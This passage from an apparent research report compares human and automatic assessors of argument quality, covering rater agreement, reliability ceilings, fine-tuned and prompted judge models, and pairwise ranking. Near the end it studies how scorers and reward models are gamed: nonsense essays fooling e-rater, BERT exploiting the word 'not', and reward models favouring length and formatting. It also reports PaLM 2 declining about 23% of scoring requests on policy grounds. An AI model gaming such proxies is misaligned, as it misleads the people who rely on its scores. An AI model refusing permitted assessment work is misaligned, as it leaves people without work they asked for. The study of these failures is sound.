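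| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 27.0% | 0.49 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 32.6% | 0.42 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 37.2% | 0.18 |
| **Effectiveness** | 0.45 | 0.33 | 42.1% | 0.13 |
| Credibility | 0.37 | 0.23 | 37.8% | 0.41 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 42.8% | 0.45 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 29.3% | 0.42 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 17.4% | 0.54 |
| Arrangement | 0.39 | 0.26 | 26.6% | 0.53 |
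| **Reasonableness** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 41.4% | 0.33 |
| Global acceptability | 0.44 | 0.39 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Global relevance | 0.42 | 0.26 | 21.7% | 0.44 |
| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 44.7% | −0.17 |
| **Overall quality** | 0.51 | 0.44 | 44.1% | 0.43 |

The share of identical scores can mislead. The experts gave identical scores more often on global sufficiency than on any other dimension, yet its alpha is among the lowest. About three-quarters of the texts have a majority score of 1 on this dimension, so the experts would often agree by chance.

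Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the corpus partly by noting that at least two of the three experts gave the same score for 87.5% to 98% of the texts. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If three people each pick 1, 2 or 3 at random, at least two of them agree 78% of the time, because all three scores differ in only 6 of the 27 possible combinations.

The experts also differed in how they rated. Wachsmuth and Werner compared the majority score with each expert's scores and with those of their simple program based on text features. On five dimensions, including appropriateness and arrangement, one expert was further from the majority than the program was, even though that expert's scores counted towards the majority. Another expert was much closer to the majority on nearly every dimension. The program also predicted this expert's scores more accurately than the first expert's, which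 may mean that this expert was more consistent or paid more attention to surface features.

### Crowd workers and students

To test whether untrained people can replace experts, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) paid 102 crowd workers in the companion study, *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, to rate the 304 Dagstuhl texts that all three experts had recognised as arguments. Each text received ten ratings on every dimension. The average crowd score matched the average expert score fairly well on appropriateness, arrangement and global acceptability, but poorly on local sufficiency and effectiveness. On global sufficiency, alpha was negative, meaning the two averages agreed less than would be expected by chance.

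The study concludes that the crowd handles the task almost as well as the experts. This is generous to the crowd, because the study compares alphas between averaged ratings with the alphas of the two experts who agreed most, and an average of ten ratings varies much less than a single rating. When Romberg and colleagues compared individual ratings on the four main dimensions (cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality), alpha was 0.31 to 0.44 among the experts and only 0.10 to 0.14 among the crowd workers.

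The crowd averages were not very stable either. Wachsmuth and colleagues split the ten ratings for each text into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts'. For cogency, alpha was 0.38 for one group and 0.05 for the other. Agreement also depended on how the ratings were combined. Using MACE instead of the average raised agreement with the experts on global sufficiency from −0.17 to 0.19 but lowered it on appropriateness from 0.54 to 0.26.

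Crowd workers agreed more with experts when given clearer instructions. Lauscher and colleagues gave crowd workers their simplified guidelines and had them rate 200 of the same texts. Agreement between their average ratings and those of the original experts was 0.46 on cogency and 0.48 on reasonableness, compared with 0.27 and 0.13 for the earlier crowd on those texts. In GAQCorpus, agreement between linguists and crowd workers ranged from 0.42 to 0.53 for the question-and-answer site, but only from 0.11 to 0.21 for debate posts.

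For students, as for the Dagstuhl experts, the published agreement depends on whose ratings the researchers counted. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had 108 undergraduates rate the Dagstuhl texts and found an overall alpha of 0.37, close to the experts' 0.40. But for the 163 texts with more than three student ratings, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. Romberg and colleagues included all the students and found alphas of only 0.20 to 0.23 on the four main dimensions.

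The crowd's quick choices partly agree with the experts' scores. In 736 pairs of arguments that appear in both datasets, Wachsmuth and colleagues checked whether the argument that UKPConvArg workers found more convincing also had the higher expert score. The Kendall correlation was highest for overall quality, at 0.64. It was 0.59 for both cogency and effectiveness, so "more convincing" did not mean only "more effective at persuading".

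### The ceiling on an assessor's correlation

Suppose an assessor's scores correlate at 0.6 with those of one expert. Whether this is a good result depends on how much of the expert's scoring anyone could predict. A simple model of rating gives an estimate. It treats each rating X as the sum of a score T that all the raters share and an error E that belongs to one rater:

X = T + E

The *reliability* R of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from T. If the errors are pure noise, the assessor's scores A have no connection with them, and A can be related to X only through T. The correlation is then:

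corr(A, X) = corr(A, T) × √R

The assessor's correlation with a rater cannot be expected to exceed √R, where R is the reliability of that rater's scores. The three Dagstuhl experts have an overall alpha of about 0.40. If R is 0.40, the limit is about 0.63, so a correlation of 0.6 with one expert is nearly as high as possible.

Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of k raters is:

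R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For three raters, this gives 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, and a ceiling of about 0.82. The ceiling varies a lot between dimensions. For one expert, the ceiling is 0.41 on global sufficiency, where alpha is 0.17, and 0.66 on overall quality. For the average of three experts, it is 0.62 on global sufficiency and 0.84 on overall quality.

The IBM dataset allows a rough check of the formula. Gretz and colleagues split the ten votes on each argument into two sets of five, and the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42. If that is the reliability of a five-vote score, the formula implies that a single vote has a reliability of about 0.13, which is close to the workers' average kappa of 0.12, calculated separately by Gretz and colleagues. For all ten votes, the formula gives a reliability of 0.59 and a ceiling of about 0.77. The true ceiling may be slightly higher,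 since each half had less information for weighting the workers.

These figures hold only if the raters share one underlying score for each argument, and if their errors are equally large on average, unrelated to the shared score, and independent of each other and of the assessor. Alpha must also be a fair estimate of reliability. It may be too low for this purpose, because a consistently strict rater lowers alpha but not correlation. In that case, the real ceiling is higher.

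The most troublesome assumption is that the shared score, T, measures the quality of the argument. If all the raters favour long texts, T includes that preference, and adding raters wouldn't correct for it because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

### Error or difference of perspective

The calculation treats disagreement as noise. Romberg and colleagues reject this as a general approach because they see argument quality as unavoidably subjective, so that several assessments of one argument can be valid. They argue that averaging ratings loses information and that a majority vote can erase a minority's judgments altogether. They favour *perspectivism*, in which researchers keep each person's ratings and train models to predict the range of opinion or the view of a particular group.

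Existing data makes this difficult. Of the 103 datasets in the survey, only 24 include individual ratings. The creators of 45 say nothing about the raters' backgrounds, and the creators of only five chose raters to balance characteristics such as gender or political views. In three cases, researchers removed raters for disagreeing with the others, which makes agreement look higher and may exclude the people whose views a perspectivist wants to include.

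Romberg and colleagues imagined a model that perfectly reproduces one group's average ratings, then compared it with another group. On effectiveness, a perfect model of the Dagstuhl experts would miss the students' averages by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Some of this gap would appear even if the groups held the same views, because averages of a few ratings are noisy. In the companion study, the two halves of the crowd differed sharply even though there is no obvious reason for their perspectives to differ.

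Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate mistakes from legitimate differences. They argue that low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who had helped devise the dimensions, shows how subjective the task is. But vague definitions or inconsistent scoring would also produce low agreement.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation, at least in the IBM data. The workers' average kappa was 0.12 when they judged an argument's quality and 0.83 when they identified which side it was on, so they had evidently read the arguments. They may have differed in how good an argument had to be before they would recommend it. Lauscher and colleagues improved their results by simplifying the guidelines, which suggests that some disagreement comes from confusion about the task.

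Other disagreements remain after discussion. Lauscher and colleagues describe a post that defends censorship on the ground that "Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged" otherwise. Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. The one who gave it 1 took it at face value, while the one who gave it 5 read it as effective irony. Their average score, 2.7, fits neither reading. Having the same people rate the same arguments again some weeks later would be one way to separate noise from real differences in outlook, because only the differences in outlook should persist.

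The definitions of the dimensions also help decide between the two views. Effectiveness, credibility, emotional appeal and global acceptability are all defined in relation to an audience, so perspectivism suits them. If the councillor's passage persuades parents but not delivery drivers, a middling average reflects neither group's judgement. Perspectivism probably suits appropriateness too, since people have different ideas of what tone fits an occasion.

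Local acceptability, local relevance and local sufficiency concern what it is rational to believe or conclude. If two raters with the same information score these differently, they can't easily both be right, so it makes more sense to treat their disagreement as error. The same is largely true of global sufficiency, because raters can list the foreseeable objections and check whether the argument answers them. Clarity and arrangement are mixed, because a garbled sentence is a fault for everyone but a technical term is unclear only to some readers. Cogency mostly follows the three local dimensions, while reasonableness and overall quality combine judgments where disagreement is error with judgments that depend on the reader.

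How much the experts agree on a dimension doesn't show which view of it is right. They agreed less on local sufficiency (0.27) than on effectiveness (0.33), even though only effectiveness depends on the audience.

Even where disagreement comes from error, combining the ratings may be the wrong remedy. Suppose three people rate the local sufficiency of the councillor's passage. The only one who has heard about the rebuilt junctions gives it 1, and the other two give it 2. The majority score of 2 discards the judgment of the best-informed rater. It would be better to tell the other two about the junctions and ask them again.

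Whether disagreement between raters is treated as error or as perspective also affects the ceiling. If a rater departs from the shared score in consistent ways, an assessor can learn to predict those departures, and its correlation with that rater can exceed √R. For effectiveness, the assessor may then have learned what persuades a particular kind of reader, but for local sufficiency it has more likely learned one person's mistakes.

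## How automatic assessors work and how closely they match people

For years, researchers built argument assessors by collecting human ratings and training a program to predict them. A judge model can instead score an argument from written instructions, without seeing any ratings. Assessors of this kind are much easier to build, but tests on the standard datasets don't show that they match human ratings more closely.

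### Hand-made features

The program that Wachsmuth and Werner tested on the Dagstuhl texts is typical of the oldest design. It takes only the argument's text and turns it into a long list of numbers. These cover wording, spelling, pronouns, length, grammatical patterns, readability, links, hedges such as "certainly", and emojis. For the councillor's passage, the list would include counts of 36 words, three sentences, no spelling errors and one "our".

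The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features and the w's are their weights. Training sets b and the weights so that the predictions are close to the experts' average scores. The output is a number on the experts' scale of 1 to 3. Each of the fifteen dimensions has its own set of weights.

If the passage claimed that injuries in the next town *rose* by a fifth, the program would extract nearly the same features and give it nearly the same score. The program works only to the extent that better arguments also differ from worse ones in those features.

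The program's bias towards longer arguments is hard to remove. When the researchers removed length from the full list of features, the errors hardly changed, probably because many of the others vary with length too.

Lauscher and colleagues tried a similar but richer set of features on the much larger GAQCorpus. Predictions from these features correlated at 0.40 to 0.53 with the average of the linguists' and crowd workers' scores, depending on the dimension and the type of text. Predictions from the number of characters alone correlated with those scores at 0.34 to 0.44. For the cogency of debate posts, character count did slightly better than the full set of features.

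### Fine-tuned encoders

The next design replaced hand-made features with an *encoder*, a language model that turns a text into numbers instead of continuing it. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT had learned much about language by predicting missing words in a large body of text, so researchers could adapt it to assess argument quality with a few thousand ratings.

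IBM built an assessor of this kind for Project Debater, a system that debated against people, and let other researchers use it until May 2024. After IBM withdrew it, Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, rebuilt it from the published description. The input is a topic and an argument. BERT turns them into 768 numbers, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of these, z, and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

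score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.88 when z is 2. Training adjusts the weights in both BERT and the final layer to reduce the average squared difference between the model's scores and the human scores. BERT's numbers depend on each word's context, so they change if injuries "rose" instead of "fell". Whether the score moves in the right direction depends on what the model learned from the ratings.

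The rebuilt assessor's scores had a correlation of about 0.53 with the crowd's on the IBM dataset, similar to the original assessor's correlation. A third pass through the training data made the rebuilt assessor worse because it began to memorise the examples.

Zelch and colleagues also trained a version on the scores from MACE, the statistical model that pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. It did about as well on the test set as their other version. But on some 1,100 sentences from debate websites, it scored all but one lower than IBM's original had, by 0.34 on average. The other version's scores were much closer to the original's, with a correlation of 0.90. Two assessors with similar test results can therefore differ greatly in which arguments they pass at a fixed threshold.

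Other researchers have improved on this result only slightly. In *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reached a correlation of 0.53 with ordinary training of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They raised it to 0.56 by training the model to represent arguments of similar middling quality alike and separate them from better and worse ones, and by adding a component that follows connectives such as "because" through the text. The highest achievable correlation on this dataset, estimated from the workers' disagreement, is about 0.77.

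RoBERTa was much more accurate when the human scores of two arguments were further apart. It picked the higher-scoring one 88% of the time when the scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 63% of the time when they differed by less than 0.25. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the close pairs may have no reliable right answer, since each score comes from only ten votes.

On GAQCorpus, BERT beat both the hand-made features and the character count. Lauscher and colleagues trained one version on all four scores and all three types of text, and its predictions correlated with the average human scores at 0.49 to 0.68. Debate posts were the hardest to score, as they had been for the human raters.

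These results depend on training and testing with the same kind of ratings. When Lauscher and colleagues trained BERT on the IBM dataset and tested it on GAQCorpus, its correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.43. The character count would have done better in eleven of the twelve combinations of dimension and text type. Models trained on GAQCorpus reached only 0.31 on the IBM arguments, compared with 0.49 for a BERT model trained on IBM's own data. Much of what a fine-tuned encoder learns is evidently specific to the texts and raters of one dataset.

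Lauscher and colleagues take the second experiment as support for the idea that the IBM scores mostly measure effectiveness. The evidence is weak, because the model's predictions of cogency correlated with the IBM scores almost as well (0.311) as its predictions of effectiveness did (0.313). The model may have given the two dimensions very similar scores.

### Prompted scoring by dimension

When a judge model scores by dimension, its prompt defines one dimension and lists the permitted scores. The developer reads the score from the model's reply. The same network interprets the instructions and produces the score, so there is no separate formula to inspect.

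*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that scores logical quality from 1 to 5. Its rubric uses Toulmin's parts of an argument. The judge treats a response's recommendation as the claim and checks whether the reasoning supports it and whether the response deals with the main trade-offs and constraints. The judge is also prompted not to reward or penalise a response for the side it takes.

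In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared such scores with human ratings on all fifteen dimensions, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now long out of date. Each prompt contained an issue, a stance, a Dagstuhl text, the definition of one dimension and a choice of low, medium, high or "cannot judge". Some prompts used the experts' definitions and others used simpler ones written for students. In some versions, they also asked for an explanation with each score. They ran every prompt at least three times.

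The wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium scores with the experts' definitions and more high scores with the students' definitions. PaLM 2's scores were distributed more like people's, but it gave no score for about 23% of requests, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments on topics such as pornography.

Both models gave consistent scores when the same prompt was run three times. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 to 0.99 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.40 between the three experts. The study describes this as potential reliability, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. Three experts may notice different faults, while three runs of one prompt share the same model, the same instructions and any mistake these produce. High agreement between runs therefore means only that chance has little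 effect on the score. An assessor that gave 3 to every text over a hundred words and 1 to every shorter one would have an alpha of 1 across runs, even though its scores ignored the arguments.

To measure accuracy, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the texts to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score on a dimension. This removes much of the noise in the reference ratings, but also most of the texts, probably including the hardest ones. The experts were unanimous about the appropriateness of only 53 texts, and their largest unanimous set, for global sufficiency, had 136. On these texts, PaLM 2 reached the highest alpha, 0.71, for appropriateness and global relevance. Most of the other results were moderate, and PaLM 2 usually agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did.

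GPT-3.5 did worst on local and global sufficiency, where it systematically disagreed with the experts. PaLM 2 systematically disagreed with the students on global sufficiency. GPT-3.5's failure on local sufficiency is serious for measuring reasoning, because local sufficiency means that the premises are enough to justify the conclusion.

GPT-3.5 and the experts may disagree on global sufficiency partly because they use the scale differently. The experts gave most texts a 1 on that dimension, while GPT-3.5 leaned towards medium or high scores. This difference lowers alpha even if both rank the texts in the same order, so a rank correlation would help to distinguish a lenient assessor from one that can't recognise sufficient support.

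The study also proposes using models as additional raters, because adding PaLM 2's scores to the experts' raised overall alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. That increase took five PaLM 2 scores per text. Adding one lowered alpha to 0.37, and alpha passed 0.40 only with the third. This pattern suggests that the increase may come from PaLM 2's scores agreeing with each other rather than with the experts'.

Alpha for a group is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters. Three experts form three pairs, and a PaLM 2 run adds three more. The average falls from 0.40 to 0.37, so the new pairs must agree at about 0.34. Each further run also adds pairs in which PaLM 2 is compared with itself. If PaLM 2 agrees with itself at 0.76, the figure for one of the prompts that asked for an explanation, the averages for two to five runs are 0.40, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.50, exactly as published. The increase can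 therefore come entirely from PaLM 2 agreeing with itself, which doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

GPT-3.5 also did poorly on the IBM dataset. Wang and colleagues showed it example arguments with their human scores and asked it to score others on the same scale. Its best correlation with the human scores was 0.19, when it scored ten arguments at a time. When it scored one argument at a time, the correlation was 0.13 with three examples and 0.09 with thirty, apparently because it copied scores from the examples. It did better at choosing between two arguments. With three examples, it chose correctly in 76% of pairs with a large gap in human scores, but only 53% of pairs with a small gap.

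RoBERTa's 0.56 on the same data is far higher than GPT-3.5's result, but RoBERTa was trained on nearly 21,000 arguments scored in the same way. Unlike GPT-3.5, it could have picked up these particular workers' preferences.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

GPT-3.5's results suggest that judge models should compare arguments instead of scoring them. Judges can compare two arguments without agreeing on what counts as a 2 or a 3. But each comparison produces only "A", "B" or "tie", so the developer needs a way to turn many comparisons into a score for each argument.

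The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every argument a positive strength, γ. The probability that argument i beats argument j is:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose the councillor has three arguments for a lower speed limit. A is based on injury figures from twelve towns, B is the chatbot's passage about the next town, and C is only the claim that everybody knows slow cars are safer. A judge model compares A with B three times and picks A twice, then compares B with C three times and picks B twice.

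A beat B by two to one, so A's strength should be twice B's, and B's should likewise be twice C's. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 4. The model can now predict a comparison that nobody has made:

P(A beats C) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

With many arguments, the ratios are rarely this consistent, so a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. With those strengths, each argument's expected number of wins equals its recorded number. In the example, B's expected wins are 3 × 2/6 = 1 against A and 3 × 2/3 = 2 against C, for a total of three, as recorded.

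Now suppose the judge also compares A with C three times and prefers C twice. Every argument then has three wins and three losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths and can't rank them. The model places arguments on a single scale, so it can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The strengths are also only relative. Multiplying all three by ten changes none of the probabilities, so the councillor can't tell from A's score whether A is a good argument or just the best of a poor set.

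Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, applied this method to the Webis dataset. They asked twelve models with openly available weights to make all 13,952 comparisons for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and counted a tie as one win for each side. They compared the resulting scores with Bradley-Terry scores based on the crowd workers' choices.

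Llama-70B, a model from Meta, matched the crowd most closely. Averaged over the three dimensions, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the crowd's, a Spearman correlation of 0.48 and a Kendall correlation of 0.33. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did almost as well. Some models did no better than chance. With the simplest prompt, for example, Mistral-22B chose the argument labelled B in about nine out of ten comparisons, so its choices carried little information about the arguments. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how reliable the crowd's choices are or how high the correlations could have been.

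Ocampo and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt. The simplest asked only which argument was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger. The second added three examples from the same topic, and the third listed the sub-dimensions with their definitions and told the model to think step by step. Listing the sub-dimensions did not reliably help. It raised Llama-70B's Pearson correlation from 0.44 to 0.47, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.46 to 0.44 and the small Llama-8B's from 0.26 to 0.06.

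Argumentation theory may still be useful to a judge model despite this result. Models of this kind do their step-by-step reasoning in the text they write, and the prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so they had no room to apply the definitions they were given. A fairer test would let the model assess each sub-dimension in writing before it chooses.

The study also reports Cohen's kappa between the models' choices and the workers', but these figures can't be right. A baseline that always answers "A" should have a kappa of zero, but the study gives it 0.41 to 0.44, depending on the dimension. Random answers should also get roughly zero, but they get about 0.29. Llama-70B's kappa of 0.49, which the study calls moderate, is therefore too high.

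The published label counts allow a rough correction. On logical quality, the workers chose A, B and "tie" for 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of pairs, and Llama-70B for 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. Expected agreement is:

0.446 × 0.647 + 0.410 × 0.314 + 0.144 × 0.038 ≈ 0.42

Observed agreement was 0.53, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.19. On the other two dimensions, kappa is between 0.19 and 0.20. Even these values may be too high, because the study reports 48.3% agreement for the "always A" baseline on logical quality, but the label counts imply 44.6%. The correlations are a better guide, since random answers score close to zero on them.

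The repeat runs again show that a model can be consistent without matching people's judgments. Olmo2-7B gave every pair the same label in all three runs, yet its ranking had a correlation of −0.03 with the crowd's on the simplest prompt. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers at random, so the identical labels may mean that the runs shared a random seed.

Ocampo and colleagues suggest that different models may assess quality in complementary ways and that combining them could work better. Averaging the standardised scores of the two best models, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, would raise the correlation with the crowd only from 0.47 to about 0.49, because the two are already so similar. They correlate at 0.83 with each other, far more than either does with people, so agreement between judge models is weak evidence that they are right.

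### Stronger models

All the judge models in these tests are far behind the best models of late 2026. The most similar test of stronger judges uses longer texts. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge 631 opening debate speeches. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it would open the case for its side. The researchers replaced one member of each pair of human raters with a model and checked whether agreement fell.

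Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human raters slightly more than the raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did consistently worse, but newer and more capable models were not always better. The reasoning model o3 lagged behind on both measures of agreement, and GPT-4o had a lower kappa than some much smaller models. Asking for a justification before the score helped most of the larger models a little.

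The speeches vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than arguments of similar quality. Some came from expert debaters and others from GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic. Strong judge models ranked the sources in much the same order as people did, but scored the artificial speeches lower than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's about 1.5, almost two points below the average human score for them.

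Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write speeches on the same topics. All five judges rated these above the experts' speeches, but no people rated the new speeches. The gap between the judges' scores and human scores had already varied with the source of the speech, so the judges' agreement with people on the old speeches doesn't guarantee that people would also rate GPT-4.1's speeches above the experts'.

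Experts may not provide a reliable standard for such comparisons either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read 180 pairs of legal arguments by models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.11 if they would agree half the time by chance. Both experts rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as did the language models that played the judge. But those models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, and neither expert did.

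Automatic judges can do better on some tasks. The judgments of one built on Google's Gemma in 2026 match those of experts about as closely as the experts' judgments match each other.

### Agreement by dimension

Llama-70B's judgments of logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality had Pearson correlations of 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469 with those of crowd workers. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than another. But a model that always chose the argument it rated higher overall, whichever dimension it was asked about, could produce the same pattern if the workers' choices also overlapped across dimensions. To show that a judge measures logical quality in particular, researchers would need to test it on arguments that are strong on one dimension and weak on another.

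The table gives the main results by dimension. The rows use different datasets and statistics, so a higher number in one row doesn't by itself mean a better assessor. "Unanimous" marks results for only the texts that all the raters in a group scored the same.

| Dimension | Assessor | Human raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Fine-tuned BERT | Linguists and crowd, GAQCorpus | Pearson 0.54 to 0.65 |
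| Effectiveness | Fine-tuned BERT | Linguists and crowd, GAQCorpus | Pearson 0.58 to 0.67 |
| Reasonableness | Fine-tuned BERT | Linguists and crowd, GAQCorpus | Pearson 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Overall quality | Fine-tuned BERT | Linguists and crowd, GAQCorpus | Pearson 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Worth recommending | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Crowd, IBM dataset | Pearson 0.56 |
| Worth recommending | GPT-3.5, prompted | Crowd, IBM dataset | Pearson 0.19 at best |
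| Appropriateness and global relevance | PaLM 2, prompted | Unanimous raters, Dagstuhl texts | Alpha 0.71 at best |
| Local and global sufficiency | GPT-3.5, prompted | Unanimous experts, Dagstuhl texts | Systematic disagreement |
| Global sufficiency | PaLM 2, prompted | Unanimous students, Dagstuhl texts | Systematic disagreement |
| Logical quality | Llama-70B, pairwise | Crowd, Webis dataset | Pearson 0.47, Kendall 0.33 |
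| Rhetorical quality | Llama-70B, pairwise | Crowd, Webis dataset | Pearson 0.48, Kendall 0.33 |
| Dialectical quality | Llama-70B, pairwise | Crowd, Webis dataset | Pearson 0.47, Kendall 0.32 |
| Quality as an opening speech | Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | Experienced raters, debate speeches | Weighted kappa slightly above that between two people |

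## When assessors reward form over substance, and how to test for it

A character count did fairly well on GAQCorpus, so agreement statistics can't show whether a more sophisticated assessor is doing anything better than counting characters. To find out, researchers change the texts and check whether the scores change as they should.

### Essays without meaning

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, developed an essay-scoring program called e-rater. It relies on proxies, which are measurable features that tend to accompany the qualities examiners care about. Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that e-rater scored vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation by the number of paragraphs and their average length. ETS weighted these proxies so that the total would come close to human scores.

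Perelman and three students needed only four weeks to write a program that supplies the proxies and nothing else. Their BABEL Generator takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 such essays to the GRE's practice website, and all scored between 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Sixteen got the top mark, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random.

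ETS researchers responded with a filter. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor report that a scoring system can flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of good-faith essays, though they concede that BABEL is only one way to game a scorer. Perelman objects that students can't run BABEL in an exam room but can memorise long words and pad paragraphs. His objection seems right, because filtering out one generator's nonsense doesn't change the scoring rule. According to Perelman, the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the 20,000 generated essays in one of the ETS datasets. The experiment can't show how many real students got high scores they didn't deserve, because Perelman's team designed BABEL around e-rater's published proxies.

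### The word "not"

BERT interprets words in context, so it should be harder to fool than a program that counts them. It appeared to do very well on a test of Toulmin's warrants from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017). Each of the 1,970 items gives a claim and a reason, and the task is to choose which of two warrants connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. One warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other is that they all do, in which case the reason would count against the claim.

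Niven and Kao report in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) that BERT's best run got 77% of the test items right. People averaged 80%, or 91% if they had training in reasoning. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about topics such as search engines and monopolies to do so well, so they looked for a shortcut in the wording.

They found that "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that the warrant with "not" was correct in 61% of those. Someone who always picks that warrant, and guesses when "not" is no help, would be right this often:

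0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57

This is seven points better than chance, and it requires reading neither the claim nor the reason. On the test items alone, the cue "not" indicated the correct answer only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues too. Common words such as "is" and "do" and phrases such as "will not" also carried some information.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Its best run still reached 71%, even though nobody can do the task properly without an argument for the warrant to fit. Adding the reason raised the score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%, but this calculation is loose because it combines the best runs of separately trained models.

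Their last experiment is more convincing. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants now appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule based only on the warrants gets one right and the other wrong. On this test, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

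Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair for this model, which had only 1,210 training examples, but it doesn't follow that larger models would fail. Balancing also doesn't remove every shortcut. When they trained BERT on balanced items as well, it beat chance again, this time by exploiting combinations of words in the claims and warrants.

### Length and formatting in reward models

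Developers often get the reward for training from a *reward model*, an assessor that gives each response a number, R. They train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, so as to make this probability high:

P(better response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_better − R_worse))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with e^R as the strength. If the preferred responses in the training pairs are usually longer, even for good reasons, the reward model can fit the data partly by rewarding length.

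*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

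RM-Bench applies the same idea to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Easy" comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "Hard" ones, the wrong response does. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on content does well on both, while one that relies on length or formatting does well only on Easy. One of the best reward models of 2024 averaged 70.1% over all comparisons but only 46.6% on Hard, slightly worse than guessing.

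The Hard score reflects content as well as style, because Liu and colleagues made the concise responses by summarising the detailed ones, which removed information. For general-knowledge questions, the right concise response averages 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the wrong detailed one averages 406. The longer response contains an error, but it may also contain more correct information. The comparisons between detailed responses with and without formatting isolate style better, because GPT-4o only had to remove the formatting.

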